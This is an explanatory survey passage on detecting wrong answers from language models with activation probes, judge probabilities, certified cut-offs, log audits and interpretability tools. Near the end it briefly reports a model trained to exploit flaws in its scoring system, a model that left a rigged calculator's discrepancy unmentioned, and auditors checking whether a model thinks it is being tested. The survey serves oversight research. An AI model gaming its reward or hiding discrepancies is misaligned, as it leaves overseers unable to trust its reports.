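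This 16.8% is the residual risk from the first section, and Gulati and Wunder derive its formula by counting in the same way. Let π be the share of N answers that are wrong, b the share reviewed and R the error recall. Then πN(1 − R) errors escape review, and N(1 − b) answers remain:

residual risk = πN(1 − R) / N(1 − b) = π(1 − R) / (1 − b) = 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.168

Reviewing 50 answers can lower the error rate from 20% to 15.8% at best, because a perfect ranking would put 50 errors in the queue and leave 150 among the other 950 answers. Fifty answers picked at random would contain about 10 errors and leave the rate at 20%. The probe in the example lowers the rate to 16.8%, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. Getting the rate below 10% would require at least 112 reviews, even with a perfect ranking.

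Under this formula, error recall and residual risk determine each other once π and b are fixed, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. At a 5% budget, raising recall by ten percentage points lowers the residual risk by 2.1 points if 20% of answers are wrong, but by only 0.6 points if 6% are.

A similar calculation explains why AUROC depends on error recall at every budget, not just the tester's. As the budget grows from nothing to everything, the flagged share consists of wrong answers and correct ones, so b = πR + (1 − π)F, where F is the false-positive rate. Averaging the recall over all budgets gives

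∫ R db = π ∫ R dR + (1 − π) ∫ R dF = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

The integral of R dR is ½ because recall runs from 0 to 1. The integral of R dF is the AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. With 20% errors and an AUROC of 0.80, recall averaged over all review budgets is 0.74. Budgets of up to 5% make up only a twentieth of that range.

### The judge's YES and a probe on the same pass

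Gulati and Wunder compared two ways of reading the same computation. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. Each model then read its own solution and judged whether it was correct, YES or NO. The baseline uses the probabilities of the tokens that express each verdict:

p(YES) = P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)]

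p(YES) is a much stronger baseline than the written verdict. For Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, p(YES) had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.582 for the written verdict.

The probe reads activations at the position where the model is about to give its verdict. It uses attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Gulati and Wunder ranked the heads by how well each separated correct from wrong answers in the training data, kept the best 32 and trained five small neural networks on them. The score is the average of their outputs.

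Flagging 5% of answers with each of the two scores caught these shares of the errors. The "best possible" column is calculated from the budget and the number of errors.

| Model and problems | Answers wrong | Best possible recall | Probe | p(YES) | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82.5% | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 30.8% | 9.3 |
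| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 27.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 27.2% | 25.4% | 20.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 18.5% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 2.1 |

The probe found more errors than p(YES) in all six cases, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. For Gemma on GSM8K, reviewing the 66 answers the budget allowed would have caught 39 of the 80 errors with the probe and 21 with p(YES). The error rate among the unreviewed answers would have been 3.3% with the probe and 4.7% with p(YES). The gains on MATH were small partly because the budget limited how many errors any score could find. For Llama, practically every answer the probe flagged was wrong, so no score could have done much better.

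For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than p(YES) (0.858 compared with 0.873), a difference within the margin of error. But at a 5% review budget, the probe found 43 of the 107 errors, while p(YES) found 33. The probe's advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at 20% the two methods did not clearly differ on GSM8K for either Qwen or Gemma.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe learned from about 7,000 checked answers for each model and dataset, while p(YES) used none. For Gemma on GSM8K, the training set was more than a hundred times the number of reviews. Labelling that many answers makes sense if a program can grade them or if the probe will later score far more answers than it was trained on. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a classifier trained on p(YES), text features and other output signals would be a fairer baseline.

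Wang's study of company filings includes a baseline of this kind. Qwen3-8B answered 6,105 questions that required a calculation and got 30% of them wrong. With a 20% review budget, a linear probe found 45% of the errors. A classifier trained on four output signals with the same labels found 38%. P(True), which is similar to p(YES), found 37%, and random selection would find 20%. The residual-risk formula gives an error rate among unreviewed answers of about 21% with the probe and 23% with the combined output signals. The probe's advantage is smaller in error rate than in recall, but it remains when both methods have the same labels.

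Wang also looked at confident answers, which the model repeated in all eight resamples. Across three models, 15% to 23% of them were wrong. On these answers the probe had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single output signal. Part of the probe's score probably comes from features of the text, because in a pilot the same kind of probe reached 0.625 on a copy of the model with random weights. The probe's lead was largest for sign errors and for calculations that used the right figures but the wrong operation. Confident mistakes of this kind may be easier to detect than false facts that the model has learned.

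A probe that reads a judging pass could also be detecting the model's opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on answers where the truth and the model's opinion conflict. Lu fitted a direction to correct and wrong answers in mathematics or film trivia and applied it to the other subject. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The test used only selected cases with confident verdicts and applied the direction to a new subject, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Gulati and Wunder's probe can't simply be a copy of p(YES), since it finds errors that p(YES) ranks too low. A tester can measure the problem by calculating error recall separately for answers the judge approved.

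### Choosing the cut-off

If the budget allows review of 5% of answers, the tester scores the whole batch and flags the lowest-scoring 5%. If answers arrive one at a time, the tester needs a score threshold instead, such as the score below which 5% of the validation answers fall. That threshold may flag more or less than 5% of later answers.

Gulati and Wunder ran into a related problem in an earlier analysis, where they chose each probe's threshold so that its precision on the training data matched the judge's. The precisions differed on the test data, so they were comparing the methods at different operating points. They then flagged the same number of test answers with each method, which requires no labels for those answers.

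Some testers need to limit errors rather than reviews, for example by requiring that at most 10% of the answers released without review are wrong. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) calculates how many answers a tester must check to support such a limit. If the true error rate above a cut-off were 10%, the chance that 22 checked answers from that group were all correct would be 0.9²² ≈ 9.8%. A tester who chose the cut-off beforehand and finds all 22 answers correct can therefore claim 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

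Trying 20 cut-offs and keeping the most convenient one makes a good result by luck more likely. The standard correction divides the allowed failure probability of 10% by 20, leaving 0.5% for each cut-off. This raises the number of answers needed without an error to 51, since 0.9⁵¹ is just under 0.5%. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, the number needed rises to about 195. These numbers count only answers above the cut-off, so the tester has to check more in total.

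Balaji tried this with seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, using 67 to 158 checked problems to set a cut-off that would bring the error rate a quarter below the model's usual one. Across many random selections of the problems, the procedure failed to find an acceptable cut-off at least 90% of the time for 15 of 21 combinations of model and score. On average, it released 5% of the answers. Fixing the cut-offs on separate training data and testing them in order, starting where the sample was large enough to pass, raised the share released to 16%.

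A better score reduces the number of labels needed. In Balaji's simulation of a model with a 16% error rate and a 12% limit, when the score had an AUROC of 0.76, about 200 checked problems were usually enough to set a cut-off, and about 500 were enough to release half the answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 checked problems were not enough to release half.

The statistical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits how often the whole procedure fails, and finding no cut-off doesn't count as a failure. In one simulated setting, Balaji's standard method produced a cut-off only 0.4% of the time, and 69% of those cut-offs broke the error limit. The overall failure rate was still about 0.3%, far below the permitted failure rate of 10%. Most violations were small, with error rates typically 4% to 12% above the limit (10.4% to 11.2% for a limit of 10%). A tester can reveal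 this problem by repeating the procedure on random subsets of the checked answers and reporting how often it produces a cut-off.

An error limit that holds on average can also fail for a particular group, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a tester releases 900 algebra answers with a 5% error rate and 100 geometry answers with a 40% error rate. The overall rate is 8.5%, which meets a 10% limit, but the geometry rate is four times that limit. To detect this, the tester needs to check enough answers in each important group.

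### When the set-up changes

Gulati and Wunder also trained the probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of a probe trained and tested on the same kind of problem.

| Tested on | Model | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on the other dataset | p(YES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 12B | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.848 |
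| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.873 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.697 |
| MATH | Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| MATH | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 |

Moving the probe to another dataset lowered its AUROC by between 0.040 and 0.270. It then did worse than p(YES), which needs no training, in five of six cases. Gulati and Wunder caution that the settings also differed. The models ran with 16-bit numbers and a 2,048-token limit on GSM8K, but with 8-bit numbers and a 4,096-token limit on MATH, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop. The combined result is still a warning for testers, because real updates often change several things at once.

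A detector that used seven simple text features, including the solution's length and number of digits, had a score that fell less when it was moved, by at most 0.030. For Llama on MATH, it scored 0.771, well above both the moved probe and p(YES). But it wasn't a reliable substitute, because p(YES) scored higher in four of the six cases.

Gulati and Wunder tried to make the probe less dependent on the text by subtracting from the activations whatever the seven features predicted, but this may have made things worse. When they moved this version of the probe from GSM8K to MATH, its AUROC for Llama fell to 0.448, slightly below chance. The relation between text and activations had probably changed between the datasets, so the subtraction added a new error.

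Wang found losses of 0.07 to 0.16 between two collections of questions about financial reports, so the problem also occurs outside mathematics. Gulati and Wunder recommend using p(YES) instead when a tester can't check a new sample after such a change.

### What a flag can trigger

#### Human review

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer recognises and fixes every wrong answer in the queue. If the reviewer fixed only 30 of the 40 queued errors in the 1,000-answer example, 170 wrong answers would go out instead of 160.

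Errors also differ in how easily a reviewer can correct them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) compared two ways of ordering 720 answers for review, half of them with planted errors. One ranked the answers by their risk of being wrong. The other ranked them by that risk multiplied by how easy that type of error was to correct and how serious it was. Almost all of the first 144 answers were wrong in both orderings, but the evidence supplied with the questions was enough to correct about 102 of the errors in the second and only 43 in the first.

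The second ordering put simple numerical mistakes first and left more of the serious errors unreviewed. That makes it a poor choice if the reviewer can block an answer without knowing how to correct it. Park and colleagues assigned the ease and seriousness of each error type themselves, so the size of the benefit in real work is unknown.

#### More computation

The system can also solve flagged problems again. Gulati and Wunder tested this on GSM8K by drawing five new solutions for each flagged problem and taking a majority vote. Using the vote on every problem, flagged or not, corrected 120 of Llama's wrong answers but replaced 28 right answers with wrong ones, raising accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%. For Gemma, it corrected 19 answers and made 7 wrong, raising accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%.

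Voting helps on average, so even random flags improve accuracy. The probe should therefore be compared with random selection under the same review budget. With 10% of problems flagged, the probe improved accuracy over random selection by 2.20 percentage points for Llama and 0.89 points for Gemma. It beat p(YES) by 1.22 points for Llama, whose judge was weak, but tied with it for Gemma. The seven text features alone improved accuracy over random selection by 1.21 and 0.59 points, more than half of the probe's gains.

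For Llama, the probe captured only 26% of the gain possible with perfect selection. One reason is that the probe predicts whether an answer is wrong, but the vote can correct a wrong answer only if the model sometimes solves the problem. A probe trained to predict whether the vote will correct an answer might do better, but labeling its training data would require running the vote on many problems.

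The extra computation can come from a different model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of five options: two smaller models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. Each probe uses the question to predict the chance p that its option will succeed. The system picks the option with the highest p − λc, where c is the option's cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

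The forecasts became less reliable as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest reasoning effort to 92.0% at the highest, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest effort, so some of the information was still there, but a linear probe could not use it.

A cut-off can also fail if the system draws many solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, because this favours wrong solutions that happen to score well. When Balaji selected the best of 32 solutions, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit by 12% to 52% of its value in three of the four cases with enough data. The tester therefore has to choose the cut-off using solutions selected by the same rule.

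#### Abstention

The system can also withhold flagged answers, which requires no reviewer but leaves the user without an answer. In the example, withholding the 50 flagged answers removes 40 errors but also 10 correct answers, and 16.8% of the 950 answers that users see are wrong.

Kirin tested abstention on 614 answers to logic questions. When the system gave only the 70% of answers with the highest scores, 92.6% were correct if the scores combined activations with surface features, and 88.4% if they used surface features alone. In a separate test, Kirin gave the baseline four finished answers to each question and a measure of how much they agreed. Adding an early forecast from activations to this baseline brought no measurable improvement. The forecast is available sooner and needs no extra samples, so it may still be useful when sampling several answers is impractical.

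Some systems decide whether to abstain by checking only whether a supplied text contains the answer. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a model that does this using a direction in its activations, computed as the difference between the mean activations for texts with and without the answer. On familiar data, 83% of its decisions were right, and applying the direction to another dataset lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. Such a direction is useful for catching invented answers, but it is not trained to catch misreadings of a text that contains the answer.

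### Detection without correction

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detected error could be corrected by changing the activations that revealed it. It covered seven models, from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Qwen 2.5 7B. The others were GPT-2 XL and four Pythia models, which are open models built for research. Each model answered 500 TriviaQA questions, and accuracy ranged from about 10% to 64%.

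Roy and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. They then added the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers to the activation just before the answer, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three in each direction, and no wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. The result was the same when they repeated the experiment at the last layer, or with random sampling instead of the most likely token.

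Roy and colleagues' result of exactly zero is surprising because Sadeghi and Becker's steering corrected a few errors, and so did random directions. Roy and colleagues changed a single position at a single layer, which may have been too little to alter many answers. Counting how many answers changed, for better or worse, would help distinguish an intervention that was too weak from a direction that plays no part in producing the answer. The result rules out this simple method for these models, but Roy and colleagues leave open whether changes at several positions or layers would work.

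They also compared the probes with a score based on the average probability of the answer's tokens, which did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the AUROCs in its results table, 0.761 and 0.660 for Pythia 6.9B, differ by only 0.101. Better probes may have been possible. The best one for Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.671, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached 0.758 on TriviaQA with a model of the same name and size, using a simple difference of means and far more training questions.

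The probe can give a warning before the model writes anything, which a score based on the answer's tokens can't do. Its AUROC at that point was 0.663 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen, so the warning would often be wrong. It might still be accurate enough to trigger a small extra step, such as looking up a source before answering, but blocking the question would deny users many correct answers.

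## Auditing answers to uncontrolled prompts after the fact

Suppose a company's chatbot gave users 100,000 answers last month, and the company wants to know how many were wrong and which ones. An auditor could use the same probe as a tester who flags answers before deployment, but the conditions are very different. The tester can choose the prompts, check as many answers as the budget allows and run the model again, while the auditor starts with a log of answers to prompts that users chose.

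| | Flagging before deployment | Auditing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the prompts? | The tester | Users, for their own purposes |
| Can someone check the answers? | Yes, often against a reference answer | Only a sample, and some answers depend on facts that only the user knows |
| Is there a matched clean prompt? | The tester can write one | Rarely, unless the auditor writes one and runs the model again |
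| How common are errors? | The tester can measure this, and can choose harder prompts to get more | Unknown until someone checks a random sample |
| Where do the activations come from? | The tester records them as the model answers | Usually from running the logged text through the model again |
| What does a missed error cost? | The tester releases a wrong answer, or a model that will repeat the error | A user may already have acted on the answer |

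A tester can also leave out answers that are hard to grade. Gulati and Wunder excluded 1,682 of 63,876 records, mostly because they could not grade truncated or failed answers in the same way as the others. That is reasonable when comparing two scores, but an audit of a chatbot's log should include those answers because users received them too. Gulati and Wunder also assume that nobody adapts their prompts to the probe, which a company can't assume about its users.

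Without a clean prompt, auditors cannot use some readouts, such as the one Hu and colleagues built by comparing a rewritten question with its original.

How much a missed error matters depends on what the company can still do about it. Park and colleagues prioritized errors that were serious and easy to correct, but after the fact a reviewer can help only by warning the user, undoing a decision or preventing the same mistake in future. A wrong drug dose is worth a reviewer's time, especially if the chatbot is still giving it, but a wrong film date given three weeks ago may not be.

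### Recomputing the activations

Most logs contain text, not activations. If the company still has the model, it can recover the activations by running the logged text through it. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so this reproduces the original values, apart from rounding.

Rerunning the model on a logged answer to recover its activations works only if the input is identical to the original. The auditor needs the system prompt and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer, even if the user never saw them. The tokens must also match. If the model wrote "Hartford" as two tokens but the software converts the logged text into one, every later position shifts by one, and a probe that reads a fixed position gets the wrong activation. The probe still produces a score, so the error can go unnoticed. Gulati and Wunder's software stops if the model version, tokenizer,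 prompt or prefilled start of the reply differs from the recorded run.

Storing activations avoids these problems but takes space. At two bytes per value, the 13 million activation values for a 100-token answer in a 32-layer model take up about 26 megabytes, or 2.6 terabytes for the whole log. Keeping one layer at one position takes less than a gigabyte, but the company then has to choose the layer and position in advance. Storing the exact token IDs and the model version is a precaution that takes less space.

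If the company no longer has the model, the auditor can run the text through a second model, as Rathmayr and colleagues did in their experiments. The auditor then needs a probe trained on the second model's activations.

### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Suppose a probe flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 answers at different error rates.

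| Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Wrong answers missed | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 10,000 | 17% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 2,000 | 2.3% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 400 | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% | 100 | 0.1% |

The probe is equally good in every row, and its AUROC doesn't change. With π as the error rate, R as the recall and F as the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

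precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by R/F, the probe's recall divided by its false-positive rate, which is 16 here. If half the answers are wrong, the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1. If 2% are wrong, the odds rise from 1:49 to 16:49, a probability of about 25%. For half the flags to be right at that error rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 1.6% with no loss of recall.

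Tests that contain many errors can make a flagger look much more useful than it will be on a user log. In an extreme example from *trajectory-judge* (2026), language models judged records of an AI agent's work from the text alone. Of 400 records, 300 contained a fault. The smallest judge flagged 397, including all 100 without a fault, and still got an F1 score of 0.852. If 2% of the records had contained a fault, flagging at the same rates would have given an F1 score of about 0.04. The paper recommends comparing a judge's recall with how often it flags clean versions of the same records. One larger judge caught half the faults in agents' final replies, but it also flagged about a third of the clean versions. A user log has no clean versions, so an auditor has to check some answers to find out how often the probe flags correct ones.

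It may seem possible to work out the error rate from the number of flags. If the probe flags a share s of the log, then

π = (s − F) / (R − F)

With 6.5% flagged, this gives an error rate of (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%. But if the 5% false-positive rate comes from the tester's prompts and the true false-positive rate on users' prompts is 6%, the same 6.5% implies an error rate of only 0.7%. If it is 4%, the implied error rate is 3.3%. Differences of this size are plausible because a change in the prompt can shift every score, and only checking answers from the log can show which estimate is right.

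### Sampling flagged and unflagged answers

A sound audit checks random samples from both groups:

1. Define the log to be audited, such as all answers from one month, and fix the probe and its threshold before looking at any answers.
2. Score every answer and divide the log into flagged and unflagged answers.
3. Draw a random sample from each group. Mix the two samples and hide the scores, so that reviewers don't know which answers the probe flagged.
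4. Have people check the answers against sources outside the model.
5. Estimate the error rate in each group, with an interval, and multiply by the size of the group.
6. Draw and check new samples after any change to the model, its instructions or the traffic.

Checking only the flagged answers would show how many flags are right but say nothing about the errors the probe missed. Suppose the company's probe flags 6,500 of the 100,000 answers, and reviewers check 400 of those and 1,000 of the rest:

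| Group | Answers | Checked | Found wrong | 95% interval for error rate | Wrong answers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,500 | 400 | 98 | 20% to 29% | About 1,320 to 1,890 |
| Unflagged | 93,500 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.1% to 1.0% | About 100 to 950 |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which work even when reviewers find few errors. For the unflagged group, the upper end is the error rate at which a sample of 1,000 would contain four or fewer errors 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which it would contain four or more 2.5% of the time.

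The probe caught an estimated 1,590 errors and missed about 370, a recall of 81%. Combining the least favourable ends of both intervals gives a recall of 58%, and combining the most favourable ends gives 95%. Nearly all this uncertainty comes from having found only four errors in the unflagged sample. If reviewers checked 4,000 unflagged answers and found 16 errors, the range would narrow to 69% to 90%. To estimate recall, an auditor should therefore spend most of the effort on answers the probe didn't flag.

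Even if a sample of the unflagged answers contains no errors, many may remain in the rest. If 1% of the unflagged answers were wrong, which would be more than 900 errors, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

Errors are so rare among unflagged answers that even occasional reviewer mistakes can distort the estimated error rate. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, they will report about ten false errors in the sample of 1,000, along with the four real ones. A second person should therefore check every error found in this group. Reviewers will also be unable to settle some answers, and leaving those out can make the error rate look much lower than it is. If 20 of the 1,000 were unresolved and all of them were wrong, the error rate would be 2.4% instead of 0.4%, so the auditor should report both figures.

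The intervals also assume that the sampled answers are independent, but real logs contain many near-identical prompts. WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots, includes large groups of automated prompts built from the same template. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, kept at most five prompts from any group that began with the same 100 characters. An auditor should keep all the copies, because users received those answers too, but should treat answers from the same template as a cluster when calculating the interval, because they may all be right or wrong for the same reason.

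Checked answers can later help to retrain the probe or move its threshold. The auditor then needs a fresh sample to measure the result.

### When two readers agree

Checking answers by hand takes a lot of work, so an auditor might use two models to classify each claim in the log as true or false, and trust the claims that both classify as true. This fails when both make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how often that happens and how much of it an auditor can detect without labels. The study used 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and five datasets of claims with known answers. For each model, it compared two ways of judging a claim, the model's own probability of YES and a probe on its activations.

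They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both readers accept. If the readers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Calculating either term requires knowing which claims are false.

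#### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues get a lower bound on false agreement between two readers without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both readers accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs where this happens is the lower bound, called the consistency floor.

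In their example, two readers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of these pairs, both readers also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%.

The floor misses the other four errors. Suppose both readers wrongly accept that sixty-one is larger and reject that it is smaller. Their verdicts are consistent and look just like those of two readers who are both right. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. Swapping which claim is true would make the readers correct without changing anything the auditor can observe, so the auditor cannot detect the error from these verdicts without extra assumptions. The floor also misses cases where one reader accepts both claims and the other accepts only the false one. The first reader's verdicts contradict each other, but the auditor cannot rule out that the second reader is right.

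For the same reason, there is no useful upper bound without labels. Any claim that both readers accept might be false, so the only guaranteed upper bound is the rate at which they agree on a claim.

The share of false agreement that the floor captures depends on the kind of errors the readers make. Between model outputs, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, largely because the models answered YES too often and so contradicted themselves. When Gorbett and colleagues raised the models' thresholds to correct for this, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. Probes trained on both claims of each pair learned to give consistent verdicts, so the floor missed more of their errors. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the floor accounted for only 5% of the false agreement between difference-of-means probes, while shared flips accounted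 for 73%. A low floor can therefore mean that two readers rarely share errors, or that they share errors without contradicting themselves.

Using the floor on a chatbot's log would take more work than it took Gorbett and colleagues, who built the opposites mechanically from their datasets. An auditor would have to extract claims from the answers and write an opposite for each. The guarantee fails if the two claims in a pair are not really opposites. For example, "The Danube flows through Germany" and "The Danube flows through Austria" are both true, so a model that accepts both is correct, but accepting both would add an error to the floor.

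The floor also measures the readers' errors, which differ from errors in the log. If both readers accept a claim and its opposite, the chatbot's answer may still be true. The contradiction shows only that the readers' approval is unreliable for that claim, which is a good reason to have a person check it.

#### Fewer shared errors through accuracy

Probes shared fewer errors than model outputs did. To compare them fairly, Gorbett and colleagues set each model's threshold so that its output and its probe accepted the same number of claims. These are the averages for difference-of-means probes:

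| | Model outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The first part accounted for 3.9 of the 4.2 percentage points of improvement, because each probe accepted fewer false claims than the output it replaced. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors, so activations did not provide an independent check, and two probes that agree can still make the same mistake. The comparison also favoured the probes, because only they were trained on labelled claims.

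Choosing a second model from a different family, such as Llama alongside Qwen, didn't help much either. It reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic-regression probes, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An auditor does better to choose a second model whose probe is accurate, and to measure on checked answers how often that probe repeats the first probe's mistakes.

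Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both probes accepted. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, 31% to 48% of the tenth it ranked as most suspect were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. Reviewing the most suspect claims first can therefore save a lot of work. But when they trained the detector on the other four datasets instead, it ranked claims worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests. On TruthfulQA, 40% of the most suspect tenth were false, compared with 36% of a random selection.

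A simpler method ranks the agreed claims by how close the less certain probe's score is to its threshold. With logistic-regression probes, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.657 for the detector trained on other datasets. The ranking requires no labels beyond those used to train the probes, so it is a sensible starting point for a new log.

### General tools for reading activations

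An auditor may also want to know why an answer went wrong. Several tools try to describe what an activation contains without being trained on right and wrong answers. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that make the rebuilt activation ĥ close to the original, by minimising

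‖h − ĥ‖²

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the text readable.

Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, an early version answered English prompts in Russian and other languages. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

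Two other cases are closer to wrong answers. In one, Opus 4.6 worked out that the answer to a problem was 24 but kept writing 48. The researchers suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer in training, and they used the tool to investigate. In the other, they had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator, and other methods supported this. But the final answer was correct, and the fault was in how the model reported the calculator's result. The researchers knew about both problems before they used the tool, so these cases show how it can help explain an error but not whether it can find one.

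An AI agent using the tool could also uncover the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, even though the agent never saw the training data. This result matters for audits of hidden objectives, but a model that makes a factual error, such as giving a wrong date, usually has no hidden objective.

Errors and length limit how practical this method is for a large log. The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't reduce the number of these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens. Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 100-token answer would produce about 50,000 tokens of text.

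The researchers used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, and they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing tests. This false alarm rate is low, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%. Even a 4% rate would produce 4,000 flags to check in 100,000 transcripts.

#### Comparing the tools with reading the transcript

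Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools add anything beyond what reading the conversation provides. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on prompts, mostly from real users, and looks for unexpected behaviour, including wrong answers. An AI agent then edits the prompt and runs the model again to see what changes.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the mistakes to 1 in 30. A log doesn't contain matched versions of its prompts, but if the company still has the model, it can create them by editing prompts this way. An investigation costs one or two dollars, which is affordable for a recurring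 error but not for each of 100,000 answers.

These experiments supplied the questions for the test. A second AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short descriptions. The third tool was the natural language autoencoder. The AUROCs for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts show how well each agent separated edits that mattered from edits that didn't:

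| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The tools helped with some individual errors. For example, when Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, the descriptions correctly suggested a memorised association. Misleading descriptions in other cases cancelled out these gains.

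Karvonen and colleagues also revisited the published case studies of the natural language autoencoder. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In the case of 24 and 48, each model named the reported cause among its first three guesses in all ten of its attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the cause, which may have helped the models, but the result suggests that a good reader could have reached the same hypothesis without activations.

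This is only indirect evidence about finding wrong answers. The test was about what caused a behaviour that the system had already found by reading the replies. Such a search would often miss a plausible but false birthday, which a probe might help detect. CHIVE also left out behaviours that occurred in fewer than 30% of replies, so it provides little evidence about occasional errors. None of the three tools was a probe trained on checked answers.

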